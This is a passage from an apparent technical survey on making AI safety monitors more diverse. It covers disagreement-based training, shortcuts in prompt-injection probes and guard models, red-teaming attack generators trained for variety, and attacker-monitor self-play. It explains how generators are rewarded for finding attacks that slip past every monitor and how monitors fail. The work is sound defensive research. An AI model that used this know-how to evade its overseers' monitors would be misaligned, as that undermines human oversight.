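These are the results on images when the unlabelled examples came from the same source as the test data. The D-BAT column gives the result for whichever of the two models had higher accuracy on validation data.

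| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matches the label only in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Clothing, with a digit alongside as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Cars and trucks, with a digit alongside as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Birds, with the background as a partial shortcut | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Household objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% |

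The gains were largest where the researchers had built in a perfect shortcut. The gains shrank in some tasks when the unlabelled examples differed from the test examples. When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on cars and trucks fell from 73.3% to 58.0%.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* describes a similar method, DivDis, which trains several output layers, or *heads*, on top of one shared network. Its objective is

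sum of the heads' cross-entropies + λ₁ × sum over pairs of I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ × sum of KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

I is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Two heads that always disagree have as much mutual information as two that always agree, so inverting another head's verdicts does not reduce I. The last term keeps each head from giving nearly all the unlabelled examples the same label, by comparing its share of each label with an expected share p(y). Each training step takes one labelled and one unlabelled batch, computes all three terms and updates the whole network.

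The heads then disagree on many examples. To choose between them, Lee and colleagues have a person label the few examples on which the heads disagree most, and they keep the head that gets the most right. They tested this on bird photographs where every waterbird in the training set had water behind it and every landbird had land. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, using 16 labels to choose between two heads. An ordinary ensemble was right 34.8% of the time, and choosing its better member with the same procedure raised this only to 36.0%. Choosing between members can't help if none of them has learned the right cue. DivDis did worse on a dataset of faces, where it was right 55% of the time in the worst group. Another method reached 81% there, but only when its developers tuned it with labels for the shortcut.

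An operator with an any-flag rule can keep more than one monitor. Labelling the texts on which the monitors disagree is still useful, because the harmful ones show which attacks each monitor catches that others miss, and the harmless ones show how many false alarms it adds. In the example with two cues, the topic-word monitor would add nothing useful to a perfect aim monitor, but real aim monitors make mistakes, and an attacker who disguises the aim of a request may leave the topic words in.

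### When disagreement helps

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) retested both methods and found that each needs a different mix of unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was wrong on every unlabelled example, and DivDis worked best when it was right on exactly half. Moving away from the best mix lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. If the shortcut is right on all the unlabelled examples, neither method can distinguish it from the real cue.

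Ordinary user traffic is therefore a poor source of unlabelled data for monitors, since nearly all of it is harmless text with no dangerous words, which a monitor would classify the same way using either cue. If the existing monitor passes 99.9% of this traffic, D-BAT's penalty would push the new monitor to flag that same 99.9%, almost all of it harmless. DivDis's penalty would do little to make two heads differ, because identical heads that each flag 0.1% of the traffic have mutual information of only about 0.008, compared with 0.69 if they each flag half. A developer would have to collect borderline requests deliberately.

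More than one cue must also predict harm in the labelled data. If only the user's aim does, a second monitor can't fit the labels using anything else. It can still satisfy the penalty with meaningless differences. Benoit and colleagues proved that a large set of classifiers can all fit the training data, with every pair disagreeing on at least half of the new examples, without any of them beating random guessing on those examples. A monitor might also learn to recognise the unlabelled data, perhaps by its formatting, and reverse its verdicts only there. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails in this way whenever telling labelled from unlabelled data is easier than learning another cue. A commenter on *Different way classifiers can be diverse* points out that classifiers rewarded for ranking examples differently can solve the task the same way and then reverse the order within each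 class.

The choice of pretrained model also matters a great deal. In the retest, the gap between the best and second-best combination of architecture and pretraining was 10 to 20 points, and training up to five members instead of two didn't close it. Those figures are for the best single member, so we can't tell from them whether extra members would reduce joint misses. Neither Benoit and colleagues nor the teams that proposed these methods tested safety monitors.

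A more basic objection is that a developer who can collect requests whose topic does not match their aim can usually label some of them and add them to the training data, which directly discourages the monitor from relying on the shortcut. Disagreement training is better mainly when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

### Probes that learned the conversation

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (October 2026) found a shortcut of this kind and removed much of it by changing the data. They studied probes on six open models that work as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The probes are meant to flag when the text an agent has just read contains an attacker's instructions. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they also differ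 from the attacks in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

Kale and Vishwanath first tried a classifier that uses no information from the model or the words, only seven numbers, four about the position in the conversation and three about text lengths. In applications it had trained on, its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to that of the real probes. When they compared each attack with its *clean twin*, the same moment of the same task without the injection, the classifier's AUC fell to 0.65–0.75. The usual probes flagged 80% of clean twins at their default threshold. They also flagged 98% of *look-alikes*, in which a harmless notice has the same formatting as an attack.

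The remedy was to add clean conversations (including the twins) and look-alikes to the training data as harmless examples, and to add some attacks stripped of their formatting. The table shows medians over the six models for the same type of classifier trained with and without this data.

| Share flagged | Known applications, usual data | Known applications, matched data | New applications, usual data | New applications, matched data |
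|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks without formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| Attacks that fooled the agent (stricter threshold) | 91% | 95% | 69% | 82% |

Each addition reduced false alarms from the shortcut it targeted. In known applications, adding only twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%.

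In new applications, the retrained probes missed many more of the unformatted attacks than the original probes did at the default threshold. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of a new application's own normal traffic, the original probes caught 87% of the attacks that fooled the agent, and the retrained probes caught 74%. Most clean twins score below a threshold that strict anyway, so it hides much of the probes' reliance on the shortcut. The study used one benchmark and no adaptive attacks.

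Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text filter, which weights words by how distinctive they are and has no access to the model's activations. It flagged 81% of look-alikes in known applications when trained on the usual data, and 4% when trained on the matched data. Although a probe and a word-based filter have very different architectures, both learned the formatting shortcut because it was present in the data used to train them. The filter couldn't learn the position shortcut, since it reads only the latest text. A monitor's input therefore limits which shortcuts it can learn. This is one reason to pair a probe with a guard model, though pairing them gives no protection against a shortcut that both can detect.

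In that study the shared shortcut mostly caused false alarms, which do less harm under an any-flag rule if the monitors raise them together. Guard models can also share shortcuts that cause misses. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited nine guard models in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. For three guards whose training data had the same labelling imbalance, a superficial change turned 16% to 38% of harmful responses from flagged to missed, compared with 5% to 6% for two guards trained on differently built data. The guards differed in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole gap. Still, an attacker could try the same change on all three guards with the imbalance.

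Guard-model developers can use matched examples too. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI divided its safety policy into 2,940 subcategories and paired the harmful requests with harmless ones that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the aim. On average across seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These averages don't isolate the effect of the pairs.

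Better data could make monitors more alike, because they would all learn the right cue and share whatever errors remain. It can still reduce the share of attacks that every monitor misses. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors have a correlation φ of 0.1, 1.9% of attacks get past both. If better data cut each miss rate to 3% but raised φ to 0.5, 1.5% would get past both.

### One attack family for each monitor

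A simpler way to make monitors differ is to train each one on different data. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) describes an ensemble in which each member is a copy of the small classifier Prompt Guard 2, fine-tuned on one dataset of attacks. The developer can respond to a new kind of attack by adding a member trained on it, without retraining the others, which could make them worse at what they already do well.

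However, specialists can perform very poorly outside their own data. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one of two collections of harmful requests and tested them on two others. Probes trained on one collection recognised 0% to 15% of the new harmful requests, and those trained on the other recognised 10% to 43%. Specialists can also raise many false alarms. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), detectors trained on one dataset flagged an average of 33% to 47% of harmless texts in others, depending on the method.

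In other cases, the choice of training slice hardly affects overall performance. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts selected attention heads in the protected model. When trained on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised jailbreaks together, the defence rejected 96.6% of attacks. When trained on only one of the three, it rejected 96.4%, 98.3% and 97.2%, respectively, and treated harmless prompts similarly. The three versions could still miss different attacks, but their similar averages don't show that training on separate slices made them specialise.

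Training one monitor on all the data has two advantages over training separate monitors on slices of it. The monitor gets more examples, which seems to help with unfamiliar attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time and partly attributes the differences in detection to how much training data remained. Pooling can also discourage shortcuts. If one family of attacks always has odd formatting and another always has role-play, a monitor trained on only one family can rely on that family's quirk. Training on both puts some pressure on the monitor to learn what the families share, though it could still learn the two shortcuts separately.

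Whether slicing works better than pooling depends on how much the specialists' misses overlap. Suppose two specialists each miss 40% of a new family of attacks, and a pooled monitor misses 20%. The pair misses fewer attacks than the pooled monitor only if φ, the correlation between the specialists' misses, is below about 0.17. This comparison leaves out the extra false alarms from running two monitors. Both the pair and the pooled monitor would do well on a family that one specialist was trained extensively on.

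If a developer does split the data, it makes sense to split only the attacks and give every monitor all the harmless examples, including the ones matched to attacks. Otherwise, a monitor trained on one attack family may flag harmless look-alikes of another family when the other monitors don't. A milder split would leave a different attack family out of each monitor's training data. With four families, each monitor would train on about three-quarters of the attacks, and its miss rate on the omitted family would estimate how well it handles new kinds of attacks.

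## Training attack generators to find different weaknesses

An attack generator can write thousands of attacks for training a monitor, but if they are all versions of the same attack, the monitor learns little about any other. Researchers have changed the generator's training objective in several ways to get more varied attacks. The methods differ mainly in whether they define variety by wording, meaning, topic, or the strategy that gets past the safeguards.

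### Why rewarding success alone produces repetition

Most of these generators are language models trained by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a prompt x, the target model gives a response y, and a classifier scores how harmful the response is. The usual objective is to maximise the average of

R(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R(y) is the harmfulness score, π is the generator and π_ref is the pretrained model it started from. The second term discourages gibberish by keeping the generator close to ordinary language.

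Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 90% of the time, and another, which exploits a separate weakness, succeeds 80% of the time. A generator that uses both equally succeeds on only 85% of attempts, so training for success removes the second attack, although a developer would want to know about both weaknesses. Even if the two worked equally well, R(y) would not reward keeping both. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that training reinforces the first few attacks that work until the generator produces little else.

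In theory the KL term should prevent this. The generator that maximizes the objective writes each prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(x)·exp(R(x)/β), where R(x) is the prompt's average score, so prompts with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under π_ref. But β usually has to be small for the attacks to succeed. At β = 0.01, scoring 0.1 higher than another prompt multiplies a prompt's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Hong and colleagues found that raising β made the attacks more varied but less successful.

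*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator against a small Gemma model, rewarding it only for successful attacks. The generator collapsed to writing nearly identical prompts, which succeeded 98% of the time. The same prompts worked 91% of the time against one of ten other models and never against the other nine.

Newer generators have a milder form of the problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained Qwen3-8B were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained generators. But among the trained generators, the more successful ones also produced more diverse successful attacks, so success and diversity don't always conflict. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that training the defender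 alongside the attacker delays the narrowing but doesn't stop it.

### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues added two kinds of term to the objective:

R(y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E·log π(x) + λ₁·B_words(x) + λ₂·B_meaning(x)

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. B_words is higher when the prompt shares fewer short word sequences with all the prompts the generator has written so far. B_meaning is higher when the prompt's sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is less similar to the embeddings of those earlier prompts. Both novelty rewards shrink as the generator repeats itself, so it has to keep writing prompts that differ from its earlier ones in wording and overall meaning.

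The experiments date from early 2024 and used a GPT-2 generator with 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following models, the method produced more successful attacks and more varied ones than training for success alone. Neither the entropy bonus by itself nor sampling at a higher temperature helped much. A generator can be random and still keep choosing among the same few attacks, because it can't identify what it has already tried without a record of past prompts.

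The team also found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model trained to avoid them, but at least some of these look like mistakes by the toxicity classifier. In one published example, the model wrongly denied that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave that answer a 51% chance of being toxic. When Lee and colleagues tried the same method on the same model with Llama Guard as the judge, it found no successful attacks. Novelty rewards can make classifier mistakes a bigger problem, because a generator that must keep producing something new may start to find new errors in the judge.

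### Archives sorted by type and style

A developer can also decide in advance which kinds of attack to look for. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses a grid with one row for each category of harm and one column for each style of attack, such as role play or slang. It belongs to a family of search methods called *quality-diversity*, which look for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, describes the search, which works roughly as follows:

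1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a cell of the grid to fill.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's category and style.
3. Give the new prompt to the target model.
4. Have another model compare the result with that of the cell's current prompt, and keep the better one.

A prompt competes only with others in its cell, so a very successful attack can't displace attacks of other kinds. Rewriting also lets the search reuse an idea from one category in another. The method needs no training, but its success depends on how well the rewriting model follows instructions.

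Attacks count as different here if they fall in different cells of the grid, so the result depends on how well the grid's categories are chosen. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that the categories are fixed in advance and that the size of the grid limits the number of attacks. The search may miss a weakness that matches none of the columns. Attacks in two columns may also exploit the same weakness, so a full grid can overstate the number of weaknesses found.

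### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues changed the training objective instead of adding a diversity term. They used a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a method that trains a model to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. In the example with success rates of 90% and 80%, a generator trained this way would use the first attack 53% of the time and the second 47%, if each attack had only one prompt.

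The reward for a prompt combines the harmfulness of the responses with how natural the prompt is:

R(x) = exp(average of log P(harmful) / β) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

For each prompt, training minimises

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

where Z is a learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. If the loss is zero for every prompt, π(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the intended distribution. Half of the training prompts, on average, come from a store of earlier ones, so the generator doesn't forget attacks it has stopped producing.

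On models with safety training, few prompts earn a high reward, and the method alone rarely succeeded. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for harmfulness and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model to imitate all of them equally. This took about two hours, compared with nearly two days for the first stage. These were the results for generators trained against the small Gemma model:

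| Method | Success against the training target | Success against ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator with five examples | 18% | 8–27% |
| Success-only training | 98% | 0% on nine, 91% on one |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 12% | 4–44% |
| GFlowNet and second stage | 85% | 23–77% |

Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the two-stage generator succeeded 63% of the time, and the average cosine distance between its prompts was 0.68. The generator with novelty rewards had a higher average distance, 0.85, but never succeeded, so diversity figures are useful only for attacks that work.

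A GFlowNet's objective is close to the one the KL term already gives in theory, and Lee and colleagues note that for text the method is equivalent to a known form of reinforcement learning. The GFlowNet's advantage probably comes less from its objective than from better exploration and the second stage, which weights rare successes the same as common ones.

GFlowNets also treat each text separately, rather than grouping texts that exploit the same weakness. If 1,000 wordings exploit one weakness and 10 exploit another, and all earn the same reward, a perfectly trained generator exploits the second weakness only about 1% of the time. The developer would still have to group the attacks afterwards to find out how many weaknesses they cover.

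Later work made the training more stable. An inaccurate estimate of Z can cause the same collapse that GFlowNets are meant to avoid, so Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

( log π(x₁)/π(x₂) − log R(x₁)/R(x₂) )²

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the generator should produce it twice as often, whatever the value of the normalizing constant Z. The team also ignored pairs of prompts whose difference in reward could be noise, and gave no reward to prompts with very unlikely words, because toxicity classifiers often give gibberish a moderate score. The modified GFlowNet found 134 unique attacks, compared with 17 for the ordinary one, and had a success rate of 92%.

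### Generated goals and a multi-step reward

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first used a language model to write thousands of different attack goals, each with a question that another model can use to check whether the target's response meets the goal. They then used reinforcement learning to train one generator to achieve these goals. Because the goals already cover different topics, the generator mainly has to learn to vary its methods.

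The generator makes several attempts at each goal and can read its earlier attempts and their results. The reward for an attempt is

R = success × similarity to an example × diversity × length

- *Success* is the probability that the response meets the goal, averaged for jailbreaks with the score of a general moderation model.
- *Similarity to an example* compares the attack with a simple example written for the same goal. It applies only to the first attempt and keeps attacks for different goals apart.
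- *Diversity* applies to later attempts and is 1 minus the similarity to the most similar earlier attempt.
- *Length* penalises long attacks, because the generator could otherwise appear diverse by adding arbitrary text.

Multiplying the terms prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another. Suppose three attacks have success and diversity scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.05, 0.95) and (0.6, 0.5). The sums are almost the same (1.0, 1.0 and 1.1), but the products are 0.09, 0.05 and 0.30, with the highest going to the only attack that is both effective and new.

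Embeddings mostly reflect topic, so Beutel and colleagues also tried a diversity term for style. They found the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and removed those directions from each attack's embedding. The remainder should depend less on what the attacker asks for and more on how they ask. Two attacks that use the same trick for different crimes would then count as similar.

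These are the 2024 results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns use distances between embeddings, so higher is more diverse.

| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success-only training | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one step | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
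| Generated goals, several steps | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several steps with the style term | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The results varied a lot between training runs, especially with novelty rewards, where the success rate had a margin of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from novelty rewards looked fairly similar, despite their measured diversity.

Their own method had a different weakness, because the generators often ignored the specific goal and wrote whatever the moderation model would score as harmful. The one-step version achieved the goal only 15% of the time, and the multi-step versions only 3%, so much of the intended variety of topics was lost. This problem did not arise for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the target model reads, because achieving the goal was the only measure of success there. The multi-step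 generators succeeded in 35% to 42% of those attacks, with almost the same overall diversity as untrained prompting.

### When new wording hides an old strategy

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether diversity terms lead to attacks that are more useful for training a defender. It studied two recent prompt-injection generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. RL-Hammer's diversity rewards compare the wording or embeddings of whole attacks, and PISmith has an entropy bonus. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that a generator can satisfy such rewards by changing capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text, without changing the strategy.

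To measure strategies directly, He and colleagues built a dictionary of them from each generator's successful attacks:

1. A language model describes how each attack redirects the target, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm turns the descriptions into embeddings and finds a small set of recurring strategies, so that a combination of a few can approximate each description.
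3. For a new attack, the algorithm picks the strategies that best reconstruct its description.
4. A language model grades from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies explain the attack. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the *explainability score*.

A reworded version of a known attack should score near 1, and an attack with a new strategy near 0. The team then measured how well each generator's growing dictionary explained attacks from a separate published method. This score should rise during training if the generator keeps discovering strategies that other attackers use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for attacks on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two rounds, even though it kept finding successful attacks.

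PIPETTE rewards each attack for strategies that the dictionary doesn't yet explain:

coverage reward = success × (1 − explainability score)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack gets no reward for being unusual. A successful attack gets a reward of 0.1 if its explainability score is 0.9, and 0.8 if its score is 0.2. The generator also gets a separate reward for success.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals because the generator could otherwise find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training. If the dictionary covered only recent attacks, the generator could return to older strategies, so each rebuild keeps those strategies and adds descriptions only from attacks that the current dictionary explains poorly.

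With this reward, the score on the unseen attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama. The team also trained defenders on each generator's attacks, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or imitation of safe behaviour. The team then tested these defenders with three other attack methods, two of which adapt to the defender. The last two columns give the success rate of whichever attack method worked best.

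| Generator and target | Training tasks on which an attack succeeded | Best attack after RL | Best attack after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, Qwen | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith, Qwen | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE, Qwen | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| RL-Hammer, Llama | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith, Llama | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE, Llama | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith succeeded on more tasks than RL-Hammer, but in three of the four comparisons the defender trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to attack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. These three gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the test had only 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, and only one gap is larger than two tasks. PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent. Defenders trained on its attacks did best in all four comparisons, by three to six tasks over the better of the two older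 generators.

PIPETTE also collected more attacks than the others, which may account for part of the gain. However, PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer, and its defenders were no safer. He and colleagues don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause, and they haven't checked the language model's grades against human judgement. The attack success rates are better evidence that the strategy reward helped, because they don't depend on those grades.

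A single pass also misses weaknesses that appear only after the defender has changed. He and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work.

Published reports from large developers don't give enough detail for a comparison. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes a generator built at OpenAI, reports strong diversity based on qualitative inspection. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the red-teaming system for Google's Gemini 4 rewards new manipulation techniques, but Google hasn't published a list of strategies or any coverage figures.

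### One varied generator or several specialists

All the trained generators described so far work alone. A developer could instead train several and give each a different area to search. Success rates are then a poor guide to which generators to keep. Suppose a system has 100 distinct weaknesses, and each of three generators makes 1,000 attempts:

| Three generators | Success per attempt | Successful attacks | Weaknesses found by each | Weaknesses found together |
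|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with the same finds | 90% | 2,700 | 30 | 30 |
| Weaker, with independent finds | 40% | 1,200 | 20 | 49 |
| Weaker, with separate finds | 40% | 1,200 | 20 | 60 |

The strong generators produce more than twice as many successful attacks as the weaker ones, but the second and third find no weaknesses that the first missed. The weaker generators would still find more weaknesses in total even if each found only 11, as long as no two found the same one. Estimating how many weaknesses none of the generators found is a separate problem.

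Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained such a set. Their method, QDRT, uses a grid of 14 harm categories and 11 attack styles, which makes 154 cells. It divides the styles among four generators, all built from GPT-2. At each step, a generator receives a category and one of its own styles, and its reward is the average of

P(response is in the category) × P(prompt has the style) × harmfulness

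Every 400 steps, the procedure checks which styles each generator produces most. The generators then take turns, each receiving the unassigned style it produces most, until every style is assigned. The generators share an archive that stores each cell's prompts separately, and GFlowNet training reuses old examples from it.

The table shows how much of the grid each method filled. Ruby Teaming is an extension of *Rainbow Teaming* that also remembers earlier attacks.

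| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rainbow Teaming* | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| One generator before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| The same, told which category and style to use | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| One generator, success-only training | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One generator, GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four specialists (QDRT) | 96% | 98% | 98% |

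A cell counts as filled if it contains any prompt, even one that drew only a mildly harmful response. But the specialists did not fill the extra cells with weak attacks. The average harmfulness score per filled cell was 0.69 for the specialists and 0.70 for the GFlowNet on Llama, 0.62 and 0.67 on Gemma, and 0.86 and 0.82 on Qwen. The specialists also kept their lead when a different language model judged the styles.

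It is less clear that specialisation caused the gain. Before any reinforcement learning, a single generator told which category and style to use filled at least as much of the grid as the fully trained GFlowNet. Wang and colleagues tested QDRT with two, four and eight generators, which covered 96%, 98% and 98% of the grid on Gemma. They did not test it with one generator, which might have come close to those figures if trained with the same reward and archive.

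In tests on smaller target models, several generators without assigned styles did better than one GFlowNet. Organising the archive by cell helped further, and so did assigning styles. The study reports only the generators' combined coverage, so it doesn't show how much of what they found overlapped.

There is little other evidence on sets of generators. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) compared one improved attack agent with a group of simple ones. The improved agent found five attacks, all of one type, while the group found two, of two different types. With so few attacks, the difference could easily be due to chance. In another group, only one of three runs found any attacks.

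*Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a better measure for this purpose. It pools the attacks that several methods found, including some from human red-teamers, and tries them all against every model. The combined success rate is the share of test cases in which at least one pooled attack works. This rate can exceed the best single method's rate because different attacks may succeed in different cases. A developer could calculate the combined rate with and without each generator to see what that generator adds.

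Specialists may also be unnecessary when the generator is a strong general model. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to attack AI agents and counted how many of the 108 combinations of nine risk categories and twelve strategies the attacks covered. Within the first 500 successful attacks, it covered more than 95 combinations for one type of attack and more than 65 for another.

Separate training makes the most sense when learning one strategy makes a generator worse at others, which is more likely with a small model such as GPT-2. It could also help if the generators start from different pretrained models. The four specialists in QDRT all start from GPT-2, so an attack that GPT-2 can't write is probably a blind spot for all of them. To keep generators from learning the same strategies, a developer could give them a shared PIPETTE-style dictionary and reward each one only for strategies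 that none of them has found. Neither study tried this combination.

### Using the generators against monitors

The targets in these experiments were chat models and agents, and a generator succeeded by getting them to misbehave. A generator attacking a monitor succeeds if the monitor fails to flag a harmful text, so a separate judge has to confirm that the text is still harmful. A text version of DVERGE would need the same check.

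The choice of judge matters more here than in ordinary red-teaming. Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used versions of Llama Guard to score responses. If a developer used one guard model as the judge while attacking another, the generator would get little reward for any attack that both miss. Those are the attacks the developer most needs to find. A diversity reward would not help, because a text that the judge labels harmless counts as a failure however new it is. Giving the judge information that the monitor lacks, such as whether an agent carried out a forbidden action, can avoid part of this problem.

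For several monitors under an any-flag rule, the reward should also depend on the whole set. If qᵢ is the probability that monitor i assigns to "harmful", a suitable reward for a prompt that the judge confirms as harmful would be

(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_M) × (1 − explainability score)

The generator's reward is high only if every monitor misses the attack and the attack uses a new strategy. Such attacks may be so rare at first that the generator almost never gets a reward. A developer could begin by rewarding attacks that get past any one monitor, then gradually require them to get past more monitors.

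## Training attackers and monitors against each other in populations

Training a monitor on newly found attacks changes which attacks work, so the developer has to retrain the attack generator and then the monitor again. Training the two together automates this cycle. But each model learns mainly from its current opponent, and as it keeps training it can lose abilities it no longer uses.

### How training can go in circles

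Suppose attackers can write harmful requests as stories, in code words or inside long documents. The table shows the share of each kind that gets past three monitors.

| Attack | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Code words | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Long documents | 30% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose monitor 1 has just been trained to catch attacks written as stories. The attack generator learns that code words work best against it, so the developer retrains it on code words, producing monitor 2. Monitor 2 still catches most stories but misses 80% of long documents, so the generator switches to those. Training on long documents produces monitor 3, which has largely forgotten stories. The generator goes back to stories, and the next round of training leads back to monitor 1, even though every update worked against the latest attack. The generator can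 also forget how to write stories, and then nobody notices that monitor 3 misses them until the generator rediscovers them.

### Keeping earlier opponents

The remedy is to keep the earlier attackers and monitors and train new ones against a mixture of them. *Double oracle* is an algorithm that does this for two-player games. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a family of methods that extends it to players too complex to list every option for, usually by training new players with reinforcement learning. For attackers and monitors, the steps are:

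1. Start with one attacker and one monitor.
2. Test every attacker against every monitor and enter the success rates in a table.
3. Compute the best mixture for each side. The defender's mixture is a set of probabilities for drawing a monitor, and the attacker's is a set of probabilities for drawing an attacker.
4. Train a new attacker against monitors drawn from the defender's mixture, and a new monitor against attackers drawn from the attacker's mixture. Each new model is a *best response* to the other side's mixture.
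5. Add both models to the table and repeat from step 2. Stop when neither new model does better than its own side's current mixture.

Suppose the table contains only stories, code words and the first two monitors. The defender's best mixture uses monitor 1 for 22% of requests and monitor 2 for 78%. Stories and code words then each get through 26% of the time, but long documents would get through 69% of the time, so a new attacker should discover them. Once long documents are added, the attacker's best mixture consists of code words and long documents. Monitor 3 is a good response because it misses only 18% of that mixture. With all three monitors in the table, the defender uses each for a third of requests, and every kind of attack gets through 40% of the time. The attacker then gains nothing by switching, so the circling stops.

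### What an equilibrium guarantees

The final pair of mixtures is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better on average by changing only its own mixture. *Exploitability* measures how far a pair of mixtures is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each side could gain by switching to its best response, so it is zero at equilibrium. When the table did not yet include long documents, the attacker could have raised its success rate from 26% to 69% and the defender could have gained nothing by using monitor 3, so the exploitability was 43 percentage points.

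In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the defender's equilibrium mixture puts the same limit on the average success of every attacker in the game. But the limit can be high, like the 40% here, and it covers only attacks that the training can find. If the search for a best response misses a strong attack, the developer will stop too early and underestimate the exploitability.

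*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a chat model trained against an attacker gives no unsafe answers once the two reach equilibrium. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers it, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1, with unsafe answers below zero. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender tries to raise it. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender can then secure an average of zero by always refusing, so the average at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could make the average negative by sending only that prompt, which contradicts the previous step.

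"Unsafe" here means unsafe according to the reward model, so the guarantee doesn't cover that model's blind spots. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee. The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that safety games are not zero-sum, because the two sides' aims differ but aren't exact opposites. With monitors, for example, false alarms burden the operator but usually don't benefit an outside attacker.

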